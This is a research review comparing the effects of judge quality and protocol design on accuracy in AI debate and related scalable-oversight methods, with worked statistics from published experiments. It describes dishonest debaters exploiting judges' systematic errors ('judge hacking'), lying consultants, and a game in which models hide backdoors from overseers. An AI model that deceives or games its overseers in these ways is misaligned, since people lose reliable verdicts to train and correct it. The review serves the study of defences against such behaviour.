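# Judge quality and protocol choice in AI debate: which matters more for accurate oversight

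## What do the judge and the protocol each do in AI debate?

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two models argue over the answer to a question and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which of them is right. The judge is usually less capable than the debaters or knows less about the question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. For a given pair of debaters and set of questions, how often the verdict is correct depends on the judge and the protocol. The protocol is the set of rules for who argues for which answer, how many rounds there are, what the judge sees, and how the verdicts of several judges are combined.

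### The oversight problem and the 2018 proposal

Developers train language models partly by having a rater mark one answer as better than another, then making answers like the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works this way, and it depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. If a rater approves faulty code, the model learns to produce more of it. Scalable oversight is the task of reliably judging work that is beyond the rater's own ability.

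Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering progressively harder tasks. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge them. On harder tasks, a person cannot judge an answer even with an explanation, because its flaw is too subtle, and someone else has to point the flaw out. That objection may itself be wrong and need another objection in response, and so on. In debate, a second model raises these objections. Both models see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the models train by playing against copies of themselves. After training, the developer can use the opening answer without running the debate.

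The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that plays well will tell the truth, because its opponent can expose a lie. With ideal play, even a very limited judge could then settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test. Leike and others soon asked, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Whether the claim holds depends on the judge as much as the debaters, because a refutation wins only if the judge recognises it as one.

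### One question under five protocols

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a traveller choosing between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali. Suppose the traveller is the judge and Bali is the right answer. The traveller has no passport and has never heard of an express service that would deliver one in time.

In direct question answering, the judge sees the question and the two options and picks one without help. The traveller remembers the passport and picks Alaska. Accuracy here measures how well the judge does alone, and any form of assistance ought to improve on it.

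Consultancy adds a single model, the consultant, which argues for an answer the experimenter has assigned to it. The judge reads the argument, may ask questions, and then picks an answer. A consultant assigned Alaska will dwell on the passport and leave out the express service. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran every question twice, once with the consultant on each side, to imitate a bad case of RLHF in which raters cannot tell right from wrong. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the early experiments, Michael (2024) described a model judge that sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is right half the time, such a judge can score at most about 60%, even if it is correct every time it disagrees.

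In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. The judge sees the same kind of transcript and makes the same decision, but a judge that always agrees with the consultant is now right much more often. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions that came with a source text and 84% of those with neither a text nor an image, so a judge that always agreed would have matched those scores. Their judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right.

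In two-sided debate, a model argues for each answer. Alice says the traveller can't go to Bali because the passport won't arrive in time, Bob replies that the express service takes two weeks, and the traveller, who is the judge, reads both and picks a destination. The judge no longer has to think of the express service, only to decide whether Bob's reply answers Alice's objection. Debaters may speak in turn or simultaneously; if they speak simultaneously, neither sees the other's statement until the next round. The 2018 proposal let both models choose their answers, so both could have chosen Bali. Most later experiments assign opposite answers, which forces one debater to defend a false answer. Kenton and colleagues tried a compromise called open debate, in which one model argues for the answer it prefers and its opponent takes the other.

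Proposer-critic debate changes the question the judge decides. One model, the proposer, gives and defends an answer, and a second, the critic, is free to agree or disagree with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this format so that no model had to argue against its own view. The traveller now reads a case for Bali and a comment on that case, and decides whether Bali is right instead of choosing between two destinations. Much of a protocol can be written into the judge's instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which covers training with feedback from AI raters, one set of instructions tells the judge to rule only on Alice's original answer to a mathematics question. The judge must also count a solution as wrong if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, since Alice might cite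 theorems that do not exist.

### Several judges, and a different kind of debate

Any of these protocols can have more than one judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of combining judges. Under independent voting, each judge reads the debate alone and gives a verdict, and the majority wins. Weighted voting gives confident verdicts more weight. If two judges choose Alaska with confidence 40 and 45 out of 100 and a third chooses Bali with 95, Alaska wins by majority, but Bali wins 95 to 85 when votes are weighted by confidence. In deliberation, the judges talk before they decide. In the study, people talked in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. Model judges shared their main points, answered one another and then gave a final verdict. Some model panels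 had to reach a consensus, while in others each judge kept a separate verdict.

AI researchers also use the word "debate" for multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a problem to reach a better answer, often ending with a majority vote. No weaker supervisor is involved. Debate before a judge succeeds when an outsider who could not have produced the answer can tell whether it is right, so a result about one kind of debate is poor evidence about the other. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, falls between the two. Its judges discussed their verdicts with each other, and no discussion beat the strongest member working alone. This result concerns deliberation among judges and doesn't show what the same judges would gain from hearing two stronger models argue.

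### What judge quality consists of

Knowledge of the subject is the most obvious part of judge quality. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and that some questions require knowledge of more fields than any one person has mastered.

A judge's ability to check a claim depends only partly on knowledge of the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow the dispute until they agree on three premises and disagree only about whether a fourth statement follows. A judge who understands none of the technical terms can still see that it does. But the judge also has to do the checking. In model pairings where debate failed to help, Elasky and colleagues found judges summarising the critic's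 objection as if it were testimony instead of testing it against the answer.

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. Carro and colleagues asked people who had read a debate how confident they were in their verdicts. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. When confidence tracks accuracy in this way, a developer can act on the confident verdicts and send the doubtful cases elsewhere. Weighting votes by confidence also depends on calibration, and it makes the result less accurate if the most confident judges are wrong.

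A judge must also resist persuasion that has nothing to do with the truth. In a small example from the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, then let two players, one honest and one lying, choose which pixels it saw. The classifier's mistakes were fairly scattered when the pixels were chosen at random, but the successful lies clustered on two digits. A liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Researchers now call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

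The last factor is the judge's starting beliefs, which can undo the others. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, regardless of its logic. Carro and colleagues sorted their judges into grounded judges, who start with a true general belief about the topic, and erroneous judges, who start with a false one. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will readily accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, and will resist the true claim that it restricted an existing market. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors. These are worse for oversight than random errors because a majority vote won't correct a false belief that most judges share.

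### Hidden information and visible information

In 2018, AI systems surpassed people on few tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge could not see, as a substitute for greater ability. In their digit experiment, the debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a classifier, saw only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them, provided that the lying debater had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Later experiments replaced the image with a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story.

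In visible-information settings, the judge sees everything the debaters see but reasons less well. Kenton and colleagues used questions in mathematics, logic and science with no source text. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and showed the judge the full proposed answer. In one pairing, the debater, Claude Opus 4.6, could solve 60.5% of the puzzles by itself, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, could solve 28.8%. Carro and colleagues' human judges are an intermediate case, since no document was hidden from them but they lacked the debaters' background.

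The setting affects how good a protocol looks. When a text is hidden from the judge, a debater can help simply by quoting the right passage, and debate beat direct question answering for all but the weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested. Without a hidden text, the advantage was small or absent. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of debate's early success came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues expect future systems to surpass people in reasoning as well as in access to documents. If that happens, the setting without hidden text is the closer model of the problem, and accuracy there depends more on the judge's own ability to check.

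### Where to start: the judge, the protocol or both

Some researchers would improve the judge first. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda treats human error as the weak point and asks whether weighting raters by confidence, pooling their judgments, letting them talk or giving them more time would reduce it. Irving and Askell give a reason to start with the judge. They suggest that debate makes good judges better, because honest debaters expose their biases, and poor judges worse, because dishonest debaters play to those biases. Debate would then work above some threshold of judge ability and fail below it, although they offer this only as an intuition. *SLMJury*'s results with model judges lend some support to this view. The best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% with a third of the computation, so combining judges added almost nothing once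 a good one was available.

The opposite approach starts with the rules, which are easier to change than people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports work from 2019 on mechanisms that would let non-expert evaluators get correct answers from experts. Dishonest debaters in those experiments won by using ambiguous language. The proposed remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate, before the opponent could adjust its story. UK AISI considers this and two later designs, doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate, all insufficient in some way. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving accepts that the judge will be wrong on some small share of questions that nobody can identify beforehand. He lets the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on up to that share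 of questions, so an argument can win only if it survives this interference.

A third position holds that the value of the judge and the value of the protocol depend on each other. Elasky and colleagues applied the same format to five pairings of debater and judge. Three gained 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that does not reward a judge for always giving the same verdict, and two gained nothing. The format helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Five pairings are few, as they acknowledge, but the pattern suggests that good rules do little for a judge who does not check the critic's claims, or for one who is already as good as the critic. The digit experiment also supports this position. Irving and colleagues traced the classifier's tendency to accept false eights to a probable fault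 in the rules, which allowed players to reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest player allowed to reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke could have exposed the lie to the same judge.

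## How are judge gaps and protocol gaps measured?

To compare the effects of the judge and the protocol on one scale, researchers usually measure how often judges reach the correct verdict on questions with known answers. A judge gap is the difference in accuracy between two judges who use the same protocol on the same questions. A protocol gap is the difference in accuracy between two protocols when the judge and questions stay the same. If the protocol gap is 10 percentage points for one judge and 22 for another, the interaction between judge and protocol is 12 points, and no single figure for the benefit of debate fits both judges.

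### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It is a good measure when the judge chooses between two answers in random order, because a judge who always picks the first one scores about 50%. It works less well in proposer-critic debate, where the judge rules a single proposed answer right or wrong and most proposed answers may be right. If 80 out of 100 are right, a judge who says "right" every time, without reading anything, has an accuracy of 80%.

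This judge has a low macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. A verdict's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is how often the verdict is correct when the judge gives it, and recall is the share of cases deserving the verdict that receive it. For "right", the judge's precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.89. The judge never says "wrong", so F1 for that verdict is 0, and macro-F1 is about 0.44.

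A second judge rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy is again 80%, but the F1 scores are 0.875 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is about 0.69. The judge gap is therefore zero in accuracy and about 24 points in macro-F1. A developer who trains a model on these verdicts would much prefer the second judge, since the first never penalises a wrong answer. The critic-judge gap compares the critic with the unaided judge on scores of this kind.

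### Allowing for what the judge already knew

A judge may give the correct verdict after a debate even if the debate didn't help. The question may have been in a model judge's training data, and a human judge may already know the answer.

One remedy is to have the judge answer the questions directly in a separate run. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave model judges only the question and the possible answers, partly to check for contamination from training data. The baseline has to match the judge's task. In proposer-critic debate, the judge sees a full proposed answer, which may be informative, so Elasky and colleagues also compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw that answer but no argument about it.

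The other remedy is to ask judges what they believe before the debate starts and measure the change. Carro and colleagues did this and found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Because the same person answers the same question twice, differences in judge ability and question difficulty largely cancel out. A separate baseline requires new questions or new judges, because people can't forget a debate they have just read. But stating an answer first may make judges slower to give it up, in which case the method would understate the debate's effect.

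### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing debate with consultancy, because it can be high even when a protocol doesn't reward a model for telling the truth. In their example, a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly choose truthfully (Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems), so the judge would score very well even though it would also believe a lie. Open consultancy in Kenton and colleagues' study, where the consultants were mostly truthful, comes close to this case.

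The proposed alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which compares a model's score when it argues for the truth with its score when it lies. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and p(truth) is the probability the judge gives to that answer. In the other run the model argues for the false answer, and p(lie) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer.

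ASD = log p(truth) − log p(lie)

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. This means a model scores slightly better by telling the truth. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. A judge who believes everything gives both models a probability of 1, so the ASD is 0 regardless of how honest the models are.

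When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the transcript is the same whichever of them counts as the agent, so the probability of the lie is 1 minus the probability of the truth, and ASD carries the same information as the judge's ordinary score. This is not so in consultancy, where accuracy depends on how often the consultant lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to both versions of consultancy as a baseline. They argue that beating a consultant who lies half the time shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time, and that results from open consultancy depend on current models being honest, which future models may not be. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes the same condition in its summary of the earlier experiments: judges do worse in consultancy than in debate when the consultant has the wrong answer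 half the time.

The objection is strong against open consultancy but weaker against the version with an even split, where the consultant lies half the time. In that version, the judge's average probability for the correct answer is (p(truth) + 1 − p(lie)) / 2, or 0.6 when p(truth) is 0.8 and p(lie) is 0.6. This average rises as the judge believes truthful consultants more and liars less, so accuracy under an even split already reflects much of what ASD is meant to capture.

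Debate differs from consultancy in two ways at once, because the judge hears both sides and each side answers the other. To help separate these differences, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes a baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge reads answers that two consultants gave independently. Comparing debate with double consultancy comes closer to measuring the effect of the exchange itself.

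Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried ASD on 100 school mathematics problems with a single judge model, GPT-4o-mini. They used squared errors instead of logarithms, so scores can range from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on its format, slightly above the unaided judge's 1.24 and far above consultancy's 0.28 to 0.37. The trial was small, and it rests on the assumption that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that has decided to deceive.

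### A worked example from 2024

Khan and colleagues' experiment is outdated as a guide to what models can do, but people and models judged the same protocols in it, so all the gaps can be calculated from its results. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen arguments and a second model call picked the one most likely to persuade. Debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds with a 900-word total limit. A consultant could write 300 words per turn and each debater 150, so longer transcripts cannot explain any advantage for debate.

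Khan and colleagues chose 21 of 30 paid workers as human judges, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Model judges read every transcript twice, once with the answers in each order, because they tended to favour the answer in one position.

| Protocol | Human judges | Model judges | Judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
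| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Direct question answering | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

The protocol gap between debate and consultancy was 10 points with human judges and 22 with model judges, an interaction of 12 points. The judge gap between people and models was 24 points in consultancy and 12 in debate, which gives the same interaction. On these numbers, a developer using model judges in consultancy would have gained 22 points by switching to debate and 24 by switching to human judges, so neither change was clearly better.

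The interaction disappears when direct question answering is the baseline, because debate added 28 points for both people and models. Consultancy added 18 points for people but only 6 for models, and that difference produces the 12-point interaction in the first comparison, between debate and consultancy. Debate looks better suited to model judges in that comparison because consultancy helped them so little.

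The comparison between judges also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as a share of errors removed. Going from consultancy to debate cut people's errors from 22 to 12 per hundred verdicts and the models' errors from 46 to 24. The models gained more in points (22 against 10), but the proportional reductions were similar, at 48% for the models and 45% for people. Compared with unaided judgment, debate improved both kinds of judge by 28 points, which was 70% of people's errors and 54% of the models'. Points are the natural unit for counting bad training labels. But an interaction that is large on one scale and nearly absent on another is weak support for a claim that debate suits one kind of judge better.

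Khan and colleagues also measured gains against a ceiling. They divided the gain over the unaided judge by the gain a judge would make with access to the story, and called the result the performance gap recovered. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so on the figures above debate recovered 28 of a possible 44.5 points, or 63%. On a larger set of 400 questions they put it at about 60%. (Where a system has to choose among several candidate answers, the ceiling is how often a correct one was available, and the shortfall is the oracle gap.)

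People and models judged the same 47 questions in debate and consultancy. The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, because judges could not see the same story twice. The 28-point gain for people therefore includes any difference in difficulty between the batches. Human accuracy in debate ranged from 86% to 92% across the batches Khan and colleagues ran, although they also changed the set-up between batches. Even judges given the same question under the same protocol read different transcripts, because the system generated a new one each time. The match between the two 28-point gains could easily be a coincidence.

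The figures in the column for models also depend on which models it includes. Valentine, a co-author, wrote in an online discussion that debate helped GPT-4-Turbo enormously as a judge, helped Claude 2.1 slightly, and gave no clear signal for GPT-3.5. On the 400 questions, stronger model judges did better in debate but hardly better in consultancy, so the stronger model had the larger protocol gap. People, however, were more accurate than the models and had a smaller gap. Whether the more accurate judge has the larger protocol gap therefore depends on which two judges the experimenter compares.

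### How variance decomposition works

With ten judges and five protocols, there are too many gaps to list, so a researcher may instead estimate how much of the variation in accuracy comes from each factor. Variance decomposition treats each accuracy figure as the sum of four parts: the overall average, the effect of the judge, the effect of the protocol, and the remainder, which is the interaction between judge and protocol.

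In Khan and colleagues' results, judge accuracy averages 74% across debate and consultancy. Human judges average 83% and model judges 65%, so the judge effect is ±9 points. Debate averages 82% and consultancy 66%, so the protocol effect is ±8 points. Adding both effects to the overall average predicts 91% for human judges in debate, but the actual figure is 88%, so the interaction is 3 points. The other three combinations of judge and protocol also differ from their predicted values by 3 points. The squared effects are 81 for the judge, 64 for the protocol and 9 for the interaction, which total 154. The judge accounts for 53% of the variance, the protocol for 42% and the interaction for the rest.

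If direct question answering replaces consultancy in the same calculation, the judge effect is 6 points and the protocol effect is 14. The judge's share drops to 16% and the protocol's rises to 84%. The judges and their accuracy in debate are unchanged, so the protocol's share rose only because judges are less accurate with direct question answering than with consultancy. Adding a judge who does little better than guessing would usually shift the shares in the opposite direction. Because shares depend on which judges and protocols an experiment includes, published shares from experiments with different line-ups cannot be compared directly.

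An interaction can also matter in practice when its share of the variance is small. Here it accounts for only 6% of the variance, yet the protocol gap is 10 points with one judge and 22 with another. Squaring the effects gives the larger ones more weight, and averaging over judges hides the result for each judge.

The calculation above ignores the noise in real data. Generalisability theory, a branch of measurement theory, treats the occasion of a judgment as a source of variation alongside the rater and the item. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, applied this idea to AI referees in a scripted wargame. When the same referee ruled again on the same moves, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed if it was adjusting a rulebook score, and 14% to 16% changed if it set the score freely. Switching to another referee model raised the share of changed outcomes by only about 3 percentage points over a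 repeat run, and Epstein says nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The wargame has no correct rulings, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Still, an experimenter who compared the two referees without repeating either would have attributed the whole change to the choice of model.

Debate results are also noisy because the debaters would argue differently if they ran again. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), in which model judges mark other models' answers, shows how to separate this noise from variation in the judging. It collected three sets of responses from each model and had the judges mark each set three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between sets of responses as between markings of the same set, so new responses were a better use of the budget than repeat markings. If debates behave similarly, an experiment that keeps one transcript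 per question and only repeats the judging will underestimate the uncertainty in its results.

### One significant result and one non-significant result

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. If they test the protocol separately for each judge, a significant result for one judge but not another doesn't show that the judges differ. For example, a gain of 10 points with a p-value of .04 and a gain of 9 points with a p-value of .06 are practically the same result, though only the first is significant.

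Carro and colleagues report that debate raised human judges' accuracy by 16.3 points on the topic debated (p = .028) and by 7.9 points on related subtopics (p = 1.0). The second result does not establish that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, which is how they describe it. But it doesn't establish that the benefit was smaller there either. That would require testing the 8.4-point difference between the two gains, which is smaller than the 16.3-point gain that was only just significant.

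The mistake can also hide a difference. In one of their comparisons of model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068). Read separately, these are a modest success and a null result, but the changes go in opposite directions and differ by 11.9 percentage points. If we take the p-values at face value and treat the judges as independent, that difference has a p-value below .01, so it is better supported than either change alone.

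A claim that debate helps one judge more than another therefore needs a test of the interaction. A researcher can resample the questions many times, recalculate all four accuracy figures each time, and see how much the difference between the protocol gaps varies. For Khan and colleagues' 47 questions, it would probably vary a lot. If each question counts as one independent verdict in each of the four cells, the 12-point interaction has a standard error of about 12 points. Using several verdicts per question and the same questions throughout should reduce that error, by an amount that depends on the individual verdicts. Khan and colleagues report p-values for human judges of .001 with a fixed transcript and .048 when the judge could ask questions, but these test only whether debate beat consultancy for those judges, not whether it helped them more than other judges.

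## How far does accuracy move when the judge or the protocol is changed?

Changing the judge or the protocol can move accuracy by tens of percentage points or by almost nothing, depending on which judges and protocols are compared. Few experiments test several model judges under each of several protocols. One large debate experiment dates from 2024. Much of the later evidence comes from automated grading, in which a model grades other models' work without a debate.

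### Four judges on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues tested up to six protocols on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, using about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. All four are long out of date, so the pattern of the results is now more useful than the accuracy of any one judge.

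In three of the tasks, the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see: a story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a hard science problem. Five tasks had no hidden text and covered school and college subjects, arithmetic word problems, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the same science problems without the explanation. The ninth task combined text with images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it. The six protocols were debate, consultancy, an open version of each, and direct question answering with and without the hidden text.

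In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, more capable models were generally better judges. Gemma 7B was the weakest, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equal, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer. They published the accuracies only as charts, so readers can't calculate exact spreads across judges and protocols. They do compare debate with direct question answering for each judge, and the result depends on the judge.

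| Judge | Debate against direct question answering, text hidden | Debate against direct question answering, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 in the last column may well reflect the same small benefit. The losses for the weakest and strongest judges are better evidence that judge and protocol interact, because the protocol gap changes sign.

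Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so its result is weak evidence about supervising a stronger model. They therefore give most weight to the two judges between them in ability. They also suspect the comparison is unfair to debate, because developers mostly train and test models on direct questions, which makes judging a debate a less familiar task. Training judges on debates might widen the gap between the protocols.

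On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge was most accurate when it could read the text directly. Even Gemma 7B was more accurate with the text than with a debate about it between two stronger models.

### Smaller changes to the rules

Most changes within a protocol had no detectable effect on accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cut debates and consultancies from three rounds to one without a significant effect. Debaters normally wrote four candidate arguments per turn and submitted the most persuasive, but accuracy did not fall substantially when they submitted the first one they wrote. Having debaters speak simultaneously or in turn also made no significant difference. Showing the judge six worked examples didn't reliably help. Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict either had no significant effect or made it less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own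 reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the transcript.

Letting the model choose its side had a larger effect, but the effect on overall accuracy depended on how often the model chose correctly. Judges did slightly worse in open debate than in open consultancy when the model had picked the right answer, and much better when it had picked the wrong one. On the tasks with hidden text, the model was right 88% of the time, so each point of accuracy lost on the questions it got right cancels more than seven points gained on the other 12%. Open consultancy therefore had the higher overall accuracy on these tasks. A developer who mainly wants to catch the stronger model's mistakes would still prefer open debate.

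Changing the debaters affected accuracy less than might be expected. Kenton and colleagues had five debaters of different strengths argue against one another in single-round debates judged by Gemini Pro 1.5. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, mainly when the judge could not see the source text and relied on them to quote it. On the other tasks, the judge's accuracy differed little between debaters.

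### What a more capable judge adds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied judge ability on a continuous scale. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees, and they rate the players with the Elo system used in chess. Every model plays both roles against every other model and receives a separate rating for each role. The ratings are chosen to fit the observed results under this formula:

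P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_overseen − E_overseer) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 100 points higher than its opponent wins 64% of games, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91%.

Engels and colleagues then plot each rating against the model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They expect the curve to have up to three parts. Below some level of capability, a model cannot play the game and its rating is flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line, then flattens again when additional capability no longer helps. The slope of the middle part measures how much the rating in that role rises with general capability. With a slope of 0.5, a model that scores 100 points higher on Chatbot Arena is rated 50 points higher in the game.

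In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the models overseen. The judge's capability usually affected the outcome more than the debaters' did. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general capability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The flat rating makes sense if the opposing debaters are equally matched, since extra skill helps both sides. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on logic problems and on story questions with the text hidden, but both ratings were mostly flat on questions about Wikipedia articles.

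A better overseer did not always help as much in the other games they tested. In one, a model hid a malicious function, or backdoor, in a program and the overseer had to detect it. The attackers' rating rose steeply with capability while the overseers' rose only slightly, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a working backdoor. The accuracy a developer gains from a more capable judge therefore depends partly on the game.

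To estimate how the success rate changes as the capability gap grows, Engels and colleagues consider a chain of oversight in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for its steps. They choose the number of steps that maximizes this product. With a general capability gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for the hidden code, and both rates fall further for stronger systems.

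At this gap, the fitted curves' 51.7% for debate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who flips a coin between two debaters is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's figure can look stronger than it is when compared with theirs. The estimate is also an extrapolation. The models' general scores spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and Engels and colleagues assume that the straight lines continue beyond that range. They used only 20 questions from each dataset. For one judge and one set of debaters, an accuracy near 70% on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 points. Combining results across many pairings makes the slopes more reliable than that, but they still depend on a few questions.

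### Judge gaps in automated grading

More recent figures on judges come from automated grading, which is only indirect evidence about debate because no stronger model argues before the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested two ways of upgrading a judge, using larger versions of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and using successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They also included two reference judges from other developers, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro.

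In three of the four datasets, the judge picks the better of two answers. LLMBar contains deliberately misleading pairs, PandaLM covers a broad range of instructions, and the third is a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena. In the fourth, Judge's Verdict, the judge gives a grade on a three-level scale.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
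| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

On LLMBar, the best judge beat the smallest by 43.7 points. On PandaLM, the gap was only 7.8 points, and a model with nearly 19 times as many parameters as the smallest scored slightly lower than it. No judge was best on all four datasets. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points on the datasets of paired answers, and none of these changes was statistically significant. After correction for the number of tests, the only upgrade between neighbouring models that made a statistically significant difference was from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, on LLMBar and the Arena sample.

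Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts with each other on LLMBar for up to three rounds, with no separate debaters. When Qwen3 1.7B was paired with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final decision. Pairs from the same family and pairs of top judges gained 0.5 to 5 points. If counted as a protocol effect, the 31.7-point gain would rival the largest gaps between judges in the study.

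They warn, however, that nobody can audit these gains. Their program extracted a verdict from each model's text. If it found none in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A, and if it found none in a later round, it kept the previous verdict. A small model that often formatted its first response badly would therefore start with many arbitrary votes for A, and its accuracy could rise later merely because the program could now read its responses. The program saved the verdicts but not the responses or a record of which ones it had failed to read. Even if the gains are real, they don't show that discussion produced better judgment than the stronger judge had alone. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself.

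### What the published shares of variance measure

Two recent studies of automated judging use variance decomposition, and their results seem to conflict at first. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributes most of the variance in a set of safety ratings to the judges. Epstein's wargame study attributes very little to either the judge or the method of judging.

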